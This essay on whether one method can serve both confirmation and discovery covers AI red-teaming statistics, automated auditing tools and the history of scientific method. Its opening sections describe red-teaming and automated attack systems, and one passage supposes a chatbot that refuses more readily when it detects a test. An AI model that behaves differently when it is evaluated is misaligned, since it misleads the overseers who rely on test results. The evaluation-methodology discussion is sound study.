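# Whether One Method Can Serve Both Confirmation and Discovery

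## What does it mean to ask for one method for both?

Confirmation and discovery are two aims of empirical research. Researchers seek confirmation when they test a claim they stated before examining the relevant evidence. They make a discovery when they find a fact, a failure or a hypothesis they had not stated beforehand. (In philosophy, "confirmation" also means the support that evidence gives a claim, whichever came first.) Philosophers, statisticians and, more recently, testers of artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether one method can serve both aims, partly because they have sometimes meant different things by "method" or "discovery".

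### One tester, two questions

Suppose a tester is examining a chatbot before its release. The company wants the tester to find out whether the chatbot meets its requirement of refusing at least 99% of requests for help with forging a medical prescription. It also wants to know about any behaviors that nobody has listed.

A tester checking the 99% claim can settle almost everything before sending the first prompt, including how many prompts to send. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts that number at 299 for a harm rate of 1%. A chatbot that fails on 1% of requests has a chance of 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%, of getting through 299 independent prompts without a failure. A tester who certifies only on 299 clean results will therefore pass a substandard chatbot less than 5% of the time.

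The guarantee holds only if the tester sticks to the plan. Suppose the tester finds one failure among the 299 prompts, decides to allow it, and extends the test to 473 prompts. Had the tester planned from the start to send 473 prompts and allow one failure, the risk would also have stayed under 5%. But switching to that plan midway gives a chatbot with a 1% failure rate two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing to about 7.6%. Changing the prompts or the definition of a refusal midway also undermines the guarantee, usually by an amount nobody can calculate.

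Sticking to a plan can be a mistake in a search for unlisted behaviour. If a reply looks odd, it makes more sense to follow it up than to send the next planned prompt.

| | Checking the 99% claim | Looking for unlisted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The tester writes it down first | The tester hopes to come away with one |
| Cases | A set of prompts ready in advance | Each prompt can depend on the last reply |
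| Scoring rule | The tester defines "refusal" in advance | The tester may have to invent one on seeing the reply |
| Stopping point | A number of prompts | Often the end of the time or the money |
| Success | A trustworthy answer, yes or no | At least one behaviour worth reporting |

The value of a null result, a test in which the behaviour looked for did not appear, therefore depends heavily on the question being asked. On the prescription question, 299 refusals in a row are the best outcome the company could hope for. But they give the tester almost no information about unlisted behaviour, because every prompt was about prescriptions.

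The AI company Anthropic has built a separate tool for each task. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Petri as a tool for exploration and Bloom as a tool for measurement. Petri is an automated auditor that can rewind a conversation and try another line, or supply the opening words of the model's reply. Bloom has neither feature. A researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios around it, runs them, and computes how often the behaviour appears. The researcher still fixes only part of the test beforehand. The description of the behaviour, the scoring and the number of conversations stay constant, but Bloom writes new scenarios on each run unless the researcher asks for identical prompts.

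### The vocabulary of testing

The 99% claim is a hypothesis, a statement precise enough for evidence to count against it. The 299 prompts are a sample. The target population is the set of situations that the tester wants to draw a conclusion about, say the 50,000 prescription requests that users will send next year. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary medical trial to illustrate the gap between sample and population. In the trial, 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment better is a claim about patients outside it.

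That step is safe only when the sample resembles the population, and AI models, unlike pills, can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that this has become more common. A chatbot that refuses more readily when it detects a test could pass all 299 prompts and still fail its users far more often than once in a hundred.

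The false-positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect that isn't there. In the prescription test, the "effect" is that the chatbot meets the standard. For a chatbot that only just misses the standard, the rate is about 5%, but it would be about 37% if the test used 100 prompts.

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of a result under one by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither. Kaur considers a test that produces no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a published set of harmful prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce this result about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate about 77% of the time. The ratio is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a ratio of about 0.07, or roughly fourteen to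 one in favour of the lower rate.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule. AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, is one example. Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or other models, for harmful or unintended behaviour in a system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the two. Benchmarks use fixed inputs so that testers can repeat them across models and over time, while red teaming is dynamic and adversarial, and its attempts do not represent a population. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, requested comments on draft guidance. Its request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool that cannot meet every evaluation objective.

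Red teams traditionally reported what they had found and how. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams increasingly also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. For example, 12 successes in 40 attempts give a rate of 30%. The red team picked those attempts in order to succeed, although the figure looks like a benchmark score.

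The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. In Bloom, a language model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Gupta and colleagues count the behaviour as present if the score is 7 or more. When they labelled 40 transcripts by hand, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 could raise the reported rate without any change in the model under test. Fixing the judge in advance doesn't guarantee that it is useful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but useless.

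### Four things "a single method" can mean

Suppose the tester reads red-team transcripts and notices that two of the ten prescription requests written as poems got through. Perhaps poems raise the failure rate from 1% to 10%.

A single method can mean one rule of reasoning, such as the likelihood ratio. Two failures in ten are about 47 times as probable at a failure rate of 10% as at a rate of 1%. This ratio is the same whether the tester thought of poems before or after reading the transcripts. People disagree about whether it deserves the same trust in both cases.

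"One method" can also mean one body of data. The question is then whether the tester can test the idea on the same ten poems that prompted it or has to write new ones. A tester who would have been just as interested in misspelt requests, or in requests sent at night, has reason to write new poems.

One method can also mean one run of a procedure. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated red-teaming system from Microsoft Research in which a Challenger writes a probe, the Target responds, and a Judge scores the response. The score then influences the choice of the next probe. A run begins by covering the listed risks broadly and later returns to those that have produced failures. The same run therefore finds failures and yields a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading that rate as the frequency of failure in deployment, because the system deliberately concentrates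 on weaknesses that produce failures.

Finally, people sometimes use "one method" to mean one programme made of several steps. Gupta and colleagues describe a typical workflow that uses Petri to discover instances of a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how widespread they are. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a broader programme that pairs red teaming with testing throughout a system's life, as part of the engineering practice of test, evaluation, verification and validation.

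The answer can be yes in one of these senses and no in another. A tester who uses likelihood ratios throughout, but writes new poems to test whether poems have an effect before believing it, has one rule of reasoning and two bodies of data. A tester can also set aside half the transcripts from a single run unread, then use them to test whatever the other half suggested. Anthropic's workflow is one programme with two procedures, so both sides of the debate could cite it.

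### Three things a tester can be after

"Discovery" also needs dividing. Sometimes testers are checking a stated claim, such as the 99% standard, which involves no discovery. At other times they want a new instance, an unforeseen example of a category already on their list. The poems are new instances because "helps with forgery" was on the list, but nobody had foreseen verse. A new kind fits no listed category. If the list held only ways of assisting crime, and the chatbot summarised a patient's file and silently changed a dosage it considered too high, the tester would have found a new kind.

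Whether a finding is a new kind depends on the tester's list of categories as much as on the finding. The finer the categories, the more often a tester will find something that fits none of them, and a tester whose only category is "harmful behaviour" will never find a new kind. The list also limits what an automated search can aim at. CART takes a finite set of risk categories as input, from jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to the gradual widening of an agent's permissions, and picks each probe's category from that set. Users can change the set to suit a deployment. The search is well suited to finding new instances of the categories in the set, but to find a new kind, someone has to notice that a response does not belong in the category the system assigned.

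The evidence a tester needs also differs. Testing a stated claim about frequency requires a count from a sample that resembles the target population. One reproducible transcript is enough to show that a new instance exists, and the judge can recognise it because its category already has a scoring rule. A new kind has no scoring rule, because nobody could have written a rule for altered dosages before somebody thought of them, and there is no rate to measure until somebody writes one. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, use the term "conceptual openness" for exploring a subject while the concepts for describing it are still unsettled.

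### Three positions

Many methodologists hold that confirmation and discovery need separate procedures. The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper distinguished how an idea arises from what entitles anyone to accept it, and the statistician John Tukey divided data analysis into exploratory and confirmatory kinds. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012), in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, complain that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before they see the data. They can then adjust the analysis until it yields the result they want, and the common statistical tests lose their meaning. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers make a dated record of their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. Someone who thinks the two aims need separate procedures can still accept a programme that explores first and then confirms on new data.

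On another view, one procedure can serve both aims under stated conditions. In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2011) propose one for fields like genomics, where one experiment may test thousands of hypotheses, each about one molecular marker. Researchers can look at the results, pick any set of markers for any reason, and then get an upper limit, at 95% confidence for instance, on how many of the picks are false leads. The limit holds for all possible sets at once, so it stays valid even when researchers choose a set after seeing the results. The procedure requires a finite number of hypotheses that researchers can list in advance, and Goeman and Solari concede that this rules out the most open-minded exploration. A geneticist can use it to learn which of 10,000 listed markers matter, but not to learn that the cause is something missing from the list.

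Others think the distinction between exploration and confirmation is itself badly drawn. Feest and Devezer find the usual notion of exploration too narrow because it covers only the analysis of existing data and leaves out experiments in which scientists systematically vary the conditions to see what happens. They also find it too broad, because almost any analysis qualifies once its author labels it exploratory, however careless it was. They remark that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment. Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, think that psychology's trouble in replicating its findings comes mainly from theories flexible enough to fit any result, and that a sharper line between exploring and confirming would not solve it. Rubin and Donkin (2022) challenge the assumption on which the case for preregistration rests, that there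 is a fundamental reason to regard exploratory results as more tentative than confirmatory ones.

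## Why did philosophers separate discovery from justification?

For a long time most philosophers did not separate discovery from justification. In the seventeenth century Francis Bacon, René Descartes, Isaac Newton and others claimed to have step-by-step procedures for producing new truths, and held that reaching a result by the right procedure proved it. Nickles (1998), in *Discovery, logic of*, likens this to logical derivation, in which the steps that lead to a conclusion are also its proof. Philosophers now call such a method generative. On the rival view, called consequentialism (unrelated to the ethical theory), scientists should judge a claim by comparing its consequences with observation, regardless of how anyone came to think of it.

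### When the route was the proof

Bacon's worked example in the *Novum Organum* (1620) is heat. He begins with a table of cases in which heat is present, as varied as possible, including sunlight, flames, quicklime sprinkled with water, and the bodies of animals. In a second table, he pairs these with similar cases in which heat is absent, such as moonlight, which resembles sunlight but warms nothing. A third table lists cases in which heat varies, such as an anvil that grows hotter as the smith hammers it.

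The investigator then strikes out every candidate that does not match the tables. The true candidate must be present in every case in the first table, absent from every case in the second, and must increase and decrease with heat in the third. Light cannot be the answer, because moonlight is bright without being warm. Nothing found only in the heavens can be the answer either, because fires on earth are hot too. Bacon concluded that heat is a kind of motion among the small parts of bodies, and expected further experiments to refine this first result.

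If one of the candidate explanations is right, and the tables rule out all but one, the remaining one must be right. The steps that led Bacon to the idea that heat is motion were therefore also his proof of it. The proof has a gap, because the right explanation may be one nobody has proposed. Bacon was roughly right about heat, but his tables didn't show that his list of candidates was complete.

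Newton's *Principia* (1687) deduces propositions from phenomena by mathematics. Astronomers had found that the square of the time T each of Jupiter's moons takes to orbit is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the planet. A body moving at constant speed in a circle accelerates towards the centre at a rate of 4π²r/T². Replacing T² with r³ gives a rate proportional to r/r³, or 1/r², so the force that holds the moons in their orbits weakens with the square of the distance. Callisto is about 4.5 times as far from Jupiter as Io and takes about 9.4 times as long to orbit. Its acceleration is therefore 4.5/9.4² of Io's, or about a twentieth, which agrees with 1/4.5².

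Newton also proved that if the period T of an orbit grows as its radius r to the power n, the force must vary as r to the power 1 − 2n. Each value of n therefore corresponds to exactly one law of force, and the observed value, 3/2, gives the inverse-square law. Someone who had guessed that law and checked that it gave the right orbits would still not know whether another law gave them too. Newton's calculation rules out other laws, provided his laws of motion are true. It does not show that the same force acts between all bodies everywhere. Newton reached that conclusion by generalising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he claimed only "moral certainty" for his results, which is less than absolute certainty, but he thought them more secure than conclusions reached by testing a hypothesis's consequences.

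### Judging a claim by its consequences

Newton's contemporary Christiaan Huygens took the consequentialist side. He explained light as waves in an invisible medium. Nobody could see the waves or derive them from observed rays, so Huygens supposed they existed, worked out how they would behave, and compared his predictions with the way light reflects and bends. He thought enough agreement could make such a hypothesis extremely probable.

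A theory's agreement with observation could not make the theory certain. "If light is a wave, it will bend like this; it does bend like this; so light is a wave" is an invalid argument, because a different theory might have the same consequence. Larry Laudan's *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?* (1981, first published in 1980) uses this weakness to explain why generative methods lasted as long as they did. Most early writers on method wanted certainty. Laudan points out that testing could have provided it only if investigators could examine every consequence of a theory, or list every possible theory and reject all but one. Anyone who thought both impossible, and still wanted certainty, had to reject consequentialism, the view that theories are justified by testing their consequences.

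Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, summarises the rest of Laudan's account. Philosophers came to accept that generative methods could not deliver certainty either, so those methods lost their main advantage. The kind of claim also mattered. Scientists could plausibly arrive at a law such as "all gases expand when heated" by observing several gases and generalising, but they could not arrive that way at a theory that explained the expansion in terms of particles nobody had seen. For such theories, inventing first and testing afterwards seemed more sensible. Nickles writes that this "method of hypothesis" was becoming the official method of science by the middle of the nineteenth century.

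Laudan explains why philosophers stopped treating how a claim was found as proof of it. His explanation does not rule out useful rules for finding claims. Geologists, for example, have good rules about where to drill for oil, although only drilling shows whether the oil is there.

William Whewell, whose *Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* appeared in 1840, kept something of both views. He divided a discovery into three elements, which Johannes Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars illustrates. The first is a "happy thought". Kepler had the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of Mars's position in the sky, and a circular orbit missed some of them by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. After many attempts he hit on the ellipse. Whewell believed that no rule could produce such a thought, but also that only a prepared mind could have it. He compared the fact that prompts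 the thought to a spark that fires a gun already loaded and aimed.

The second element, colligation, binds the facts together under the new idea. Kepler had to convert Brahe's observed directions of Mars into distances from the sun, make his idea exact by placing the sun at one focus of the ellipse, and go back and forth until the idea fitted the facts. In the third element, verification, a hypothesis must explain the known facts and predict new ones, though John Stuart Mill disputed that prediction had special value. Ideally the hypothesis also explains facts of a different kind from those it was devised to explain, which Whewell called consilience. Newton's theory of gravity did this when it accounted for both Kepler's ellipses and the slow wobble of the earth's axis.

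The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Whewell thought a properly done colligation already gives a hypothesis some support before any test. He therefore gave weight both to how a hypothesis was reached, as Bacon had, and to its consequences, as Huygens had. He used "discovery" to cover the happy thought, its development, and its testing. Most later philosophers used the word only for the happy thought, or for the thought and its development, and this narrower usage made it easier to leave discovery out of philosophy.

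### What Reichenbach and Popper claimed

Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) to separate epistemology, the theory of knowledge, from psychology. He observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps. Epistemology studies what he called a rational reconstruction of that thinking, a chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He illustrated the difference by comparing how a thinker finds a theorem with how he presents it in public. A mathematician may guess a result from a sketch, fail to prove it, and then work backwards from the conclusion, while the published proof runs forwards and leaves out the sketch.

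Reichenbach's context of discovery covers every episode in a researcher's thinking, so a mathematician's private doubts about a step belong to it as much as the original guess does. *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification* (Leplin, 1987) makes the same point about the traditional distinction in general, placing descriptions of how scientists in fact evaluate ideas on the discovery side too. The textbook version of the distinction instead divides research into two stages: an idea arrives in a flash that no rules govern, and then scientists test it. Psychologists describe the flash, and philosophers set the standards for the tests.

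Aufrecht argues that both halves of Reichenbach's distinction were descriptions, one of how scientists think and the other of their cleaned-up arguments. Reichenbach does assign these reconstructed arguments to the descriptive task of epistemology, and he requires them to correspond to actual thinking. But he also says they present thinking as it ought to occur, so the description includes a standard for thinking.

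Reichenbach also thought that discovery often followed a rule, the principle of induction, though he regarded this as a fact for psychologists to study. He even defended the "straight rule", which says that if 30 of the first 100 seeds have sprouted, we should expect about 30% to sprout in the long run. Laudan finds it ironic that a man notorious for dismissing the context of discovery championed a technique for discovering regularities.

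Later writers drew the distinction in different ways, and in a 1987 paper Paul Hoyningen-Huene counted seven versions. Some separate an earlier process from a later one, others empirical questions from logical ones, and others the work of historians from that of philosophers. Hoyningen-Huene proposed keeping only the part he thought everyone could accept, which is the difference between describing what scientists do and evaluating it.

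Philosophers usually associate the textbook version of this distinction with Karl Popper's *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Popper wrote that the act of conceiving a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor allows it. How a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists, but the logic of knowledge deals only with the tests that every serious idea must undergo. Scientists deduce predictions from a theory and compare them with observation. A false prediction counts against the theory, but if the prediction is true, scientists provisionally keep the theory.

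Popper makes two claims here, and someone could accept either without the other. The first is that there is no logical method for having new ideas. The second is that the origin of an idea has no bearing on whether anyone should accept it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how many different compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms, and the dream was no evidence either way. The example supports the second claim, and would still support it if psychologists found a reliable technique for having such dreams.

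The second claim is harder to defend when the idea comes from a procedure with a track record. If a procedure has produced ten hypotheses and nine have survived testing, we have some reason to trust the eleventh before anyone tests it. Popper derided such reasoning as "proof by pedigree". His defenders can point out that the pedigree here consists entirely of earlier tests.

The distinction between discovery and justification does not by itself settle whether a scientist may use the same observations to form a hypothesis and to test it. The tester who saw two poems get past the chatbot can accept everything Reichenbach and Popper said about where hypotheses come from and still not know whether to write new poems to test the hypothesis.

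### Is there a logic of discovery?

Norwood Russell Hanson, writing in the late 1950s, thought that philosophers had neglected the reasons for suggesting a hypothesis in the first place, as opposed to the reasons for accepting it. He took up an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who had described a form of inference called abduction. Deduction draws out what follows from a theory, and induction generalises from cases. Abduction starts from a surprise and works back to something that would explain it. Hanson's schema has three lines:

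1. Someone encounters surprising phenomena.
2. The phenomena would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, because they would follow from it as a matter of course.
3. So there is good reason to develop a hypothesis of type H.

Astronomers reasoned this way in the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. An unseen planet would explain the deviation, so Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the discrepancy.

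Critics object that Hanson's schema admits too many hypotheses. A different law of gravity could also have explained the motion of Uranus, and the schema gives no reason to prefer an undiscovered planet as the explanation. Hanson could answer that he meant only to pick out types of hypothesis worth developing. But a scientist who has time for only one of them needs another criterion, such as simplicity or fit with established theory.

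The schema also doesn't explain where the hypothesis comes from, because the hypothesis already appears in the second line. Somebody has to think of an unseen planet before asking whether it would explain anything, so the schema describes only how scientists first assess an idea. Hanson did recognize, however, that scientists can have good reasons to work on a hypothesis before they have good reasons to believe it, which the textbook version omits.

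Some later writers distinguish between selecting an explanation from a known set, as a doctor does when diagnosing a familiar disease, and creating a new one, as medical researchers do when they first describe a disease. This resembles the difference between finding a new instance and finding a new kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether the boundary is sharp.

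Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, treated discovery as a search. A problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, as in chess. Trying every sequence of moves would take too long, so a good searcher relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that save time but don't guarantee a solution. Simon and his colleagues built such rules into a program called BACON, which looked for regularities in tables of numbers. Two of its rules, in simplified form, were to examine the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, and their product if one rose as the other fell. When the result was constant, the program reported a law.

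An example with three imaginary planets shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, the relation between distance and period that Newton used for the moons of Jupiter.

| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. Since D²/P rises as D/P falls, it multiplies these two terms to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

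No step in BACON's search requires genius, and researchers can compare sets of heuristics to see which finds laws faster. Popper was therefore wrong to think that the discovery of such laws can't be analysed logically. But these laws are generalisations about observable things, the kind of claim for which Laudan thought generative methods were most plausible. The programmers also did part of the work by giving BACON the two relevant quantities.

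Carl Hempel objected in 1985 that a computer cannot devise new concepts, because it has only the concepts in the language its programmers gave it. D³/P² is a new quantity in a sense, but it comes from multiplying and dividing D and P, and those operations could not turn measurements of distance into the concept of oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that later programs produced results that scientists published in refereed journals, in fields including astronomy, cancer research and ecology. Those programs helped find things that scientists did not know, but a result can be new without containing a new concept. Hempel's objection still holds, but only for programs that can do no more than recombine a fixed stock of terms.

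### Discovery through failed expectations

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that discoveries grow out of research that does not aim at them. Most scientists, most of the time, work within an accepted framework, which Kuhn called a paradigm, and try to extend it and make its predictions more precise. The more precise the predictions, the more easily scientists can recognise an anomaly, a result that violates them. If astronomers could have predicted the position of Uranus only to the nearest degree, they would not have noticed the anomaly that led them to look for Neptune.

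Kuhn's main illustration is oxygen. In the 1770s most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies gave off. Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele independently produced an unfamiliar gas by heating solids. Chemists at the time judged the quality of air by mixing a sample with a fixed proportion of nitric oxide and measuring how much gas was left. Kuhn relates that Priestley's gas passed for ordinary air by that test. Priestley tried a larger proportion of nitric oxide only later, partly by accident, and then almost no gas was left.

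Even so, Priestley did not think it was a new kind of gas. Antoine Lavoisier had suspected before 1774 that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory, and in 1777 he presented an account of burning based on oxygen instead. Yet he thought the gas was a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat, rather than an element in the modern sense. Chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and 1777, but Kuhn concluded that nobody can name the exact moment or the person who discovered it.

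The case supports Kuhn only in part. Priestley could recognise a gas that reacted too strongly because he knew how air normally reacted. But chemists had built the same knowledge into a test with fixed proportions, which kept him from noticing the gas until he departed from the procedure. An anomaly also shows only that something needs explaining. Careful testing helped chemists find this one, but they still needed a new theory, which Lavoisier supplied.

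### Experiments that test no hypothesis

Scientists can find an anomaly only if they have a framework precise enough for a result to violate. In 1997 Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian each published a study of what scientists do without such a framework, and both called it exploratory experimentation. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, describes experiments that no specific theory drives. They are typical of periods when scientists lack a theory, or even the concepts to state their results. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four features of Steinle's cases. The experimenters vary the conditions systematically. They look for "if this, then that" regularities, and often have to revise their concepts to state them. They also try to find the simplest arrangement that displays the regularity.

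Steinle argues in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) that scientists cannot test a hypothesis until they have a language in which to state it. When Hans Christian Ørsted announced in July 1820 that an electric current affects a compass needle, researchers across Europe repeated the experiment easily but struggled to describe what they saw. The effect did not seem to be an attraction or a repulsion. Some reports spent half a page on the positions of a battery, a wire and a needle, and such a description covered only that one experiment.

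The French naturalist Charles Dufay had faced a similar difficulty in the 1730s. Electricity then meant the power of certain rubbed materials, such as glass and amber, to attract small objects, and everyone took it to be a single thing. Some experimenters reported that electrified bodies could also repel, but others denied it. Dufay first showed that the repulsion was real, by rearranging the surroundings to rule out the pull of nearby objects. He then varied how and how strongly he electrified the bodies, as well as their size, material and distance. He found that an electrified body attracts an unelectrified one, passes electricity to it when they come close enough, and then repels it. The other cases seemed to follow no rule.

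Dufay electrified a scrap of gold leaf with a glass tube and kept it floating above the tube. The leaf moved away when he brought up another piece of electrified glass, but moved towards electrified copal, a hard resin. Dufay wrote that the result disconcerted him enormously. He tried other materials and found that they fell into two groups, so he proposed two electricities, one typical of glass and the other of resin. Bodies with the same electricity repel each other, and bodies with different electricities attract.

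Nobody could have listed this hypothesis beforehand, because it depended on a distinction that nobody had drawn. Dufay's method also provided some evidence for the hypothesis. The new rule had to cover everything he had already observed, and he reported that it covered other people's experiments as well. However, he had shaped the rule to fit much of this evidence.

Dufay's work relied on theory in some senses of the word. He knew from earlier researchers that warmth and dryness made bodies easier to electrify, and he used both systematically. He also knew several theories about invisible streams of matter that might cause electrical effects, but deliberately set them aside. *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* therefore separates theories about hidden causes from empirical laws and from the concepts in which scientists state those laws. Calling all of these "theory" means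 finding theory in every experiment, but it obscures the difference between sorting bodies by their behaviour and explaining that behaviour.

Burian's example, the Belgian embryologist Jean Brachet, relied on much more background knowledge. Brachet wanted to know where DNA and RNA occur in cells and how their amounts change as an embryo grows. Burian stresses in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* that no theoretical expectation about their distribution guided the early work. By 1940, however, Brachet had a staining technique based on an enzyme that attacks RNA but not DNA, and only someone who already knew what the enzyme did could interpret the stained tissue slices.

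While exploring early embryos, Brachet found that RNA declined as DNA increased, and he inferred that cells use RNA to make DNA. This hypothesis was reasonable and fitted his first data well, but it was mistaken, and more exploration helped him correct it. By 1952 he had strong evidence that RNA leaves the nucleus and that cells need plenty of it to make protein, and he thought that the RNA in the nucleus probably forms under the influence of DNA.

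Theory can play a still larger part. The French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod relied heavily on it to design their experiments on how genes are switched on and off, and they were testing hypotheses. Yet Burian notes that at one stage they simply followed what happened over time after bacteria received known genes from another strain. Elliott therefore treats the role of theory as varying from one exploratory experiment to another.

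Exploration can also follow a detailed plan. Elliott examines a strategy that toxicologists published in 2005 for finding out which nanoparticles are dangerous. It lists fifteen things to record about the particles, including size, shape, surface charge and storage history, and many tissues to check for damage. Toxicologists normally measure a dose by its mass, but they had found that a smaller mass of nanoparticles could do as much harm or more if the particles had a larger total surface area. Elliott argues that research with so definite a target can still be exploratory, because Steinle's experimenters also sometimes knew which effect they were looking for, but not when and how it would occur.

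New instruments encourage this way of working. *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience* (Haueis, 2022) describes cases of scientists developing a tool and a new concept together. *Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) argues that instruments that measure many features at once can make exploration more efficient than testing hypotheses one at a time. A biologist with a DNA microarray, which compares the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment, no longer has to decide in advance which genes to examine, but then has thousands of results to look through, some of which will stand out by chance.

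## Can evidence support a hypothesis that was built to fit it?

Dufay shaped his rule of two electricities around results he already had, so the rule was bound to agree with them. Philosophers call this accommodation, which means fitting evidence used to build the theory, as opposed to prediction, which means fitting evidence that was not used. If accommodated evidence can support a theory, the observations that led to a discovery may also help to confirm it. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when predicted than when accommodated.

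Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate the intuition behind predictivism with three scientists. One predicts a result from her theory and then obtains it. Another obtains a result and alters her theory to fit. The third does the same in secret, then announces the result as a prediction and "confirms" it. The third scientist is plainly dishonest, but if predictivism is wrong, what she lied about has no bearing on whether her theory is true.

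In this sense, a theory can predict a fact that is already known. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit since 1859, but Einstein's theory explained it only in 1915. Popper's definition, which required a fact to be unknown when the theory appeared, would exclude this case. Most philosophers now include it because, on the usual account, Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build his theory.

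### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result could not have done so by chance, and must therefore be true. Mill disagreed in his *System of Logic* (1843). He wrote that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists should care about them. He argued that if light resembles a wave closely enough to fit all the known facts, it is no great surprise when the resemblance holds in one more case. Whewell recalls in *On the Philosophy of Discovery, Chapters Historical and Critical* (1860) that Mill also said he could probably not have written the corresponding part of his book without Whewell's volumes.

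The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis gains no support merely from being proposed before the data that fit it. Prediction can seem to have special value because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some reason for it, drawn from what they already know, while people who build one to fit the data may have no other reason for it. The earlier hypothesis is then better supported because it has both that prior reason and the data behind it. Keynes thought that a hypothesis that was only a guess has no such advantage, even if it came first.

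The philosopher Colin Howson put Keynes's point in terms of probability. One of his examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, compares Einstein's theory with a version of Newton's. Newton's theory can also account for Mercury's orbit if the sun bulges at its equator by the right amount. Suppose each theory starts with a probability of 0.4, and Newton's theory allows ten equally likely sizes of bulge, only one of which gives the observed orbit. Newton's theory with that bulge starts at 0.04, so Einstein's is ten times as probable before anyone looks at Mercury. Since both fit the orbit perfectly, observing it leaves that ratio unchanged.

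The observation still matters here. Before it, Newton's theory as a whole was as probable as Einstein's, and afterwards only a tenth of the probability of Newton's theory is left. A theory that could have fitted ten different orbits gains less support from fitting the actual one than a theory that could have fitted only that orbit.

### The null support thesis

Some philosophers have gone further than predictivism and held that evidence used to build a theory never supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this the null support thesis. Ronald Giere defended it in 1984 by arguing that facts scientists have built into a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it, so fitting those facts does not test the hypothesis or support it.

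Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. The outcome scientists obtained could not have refuted a hypothesis that fits it, but the same is true of every successful prediction. The experiment could have had other outcomes, some of which would have counted against the hypothesis scientists now hold.

Howson's counterexample uses an urn containing black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, repeating this for 1,000 draws. If 620 of the draws are black, the natural hypothesis is that the proportion of black tickets is within three percentage points of 62%. Although nobody had that hypothesis before the draws, they support it strongly, because a range calculated this way will contain the true proportion about 95% of the time.

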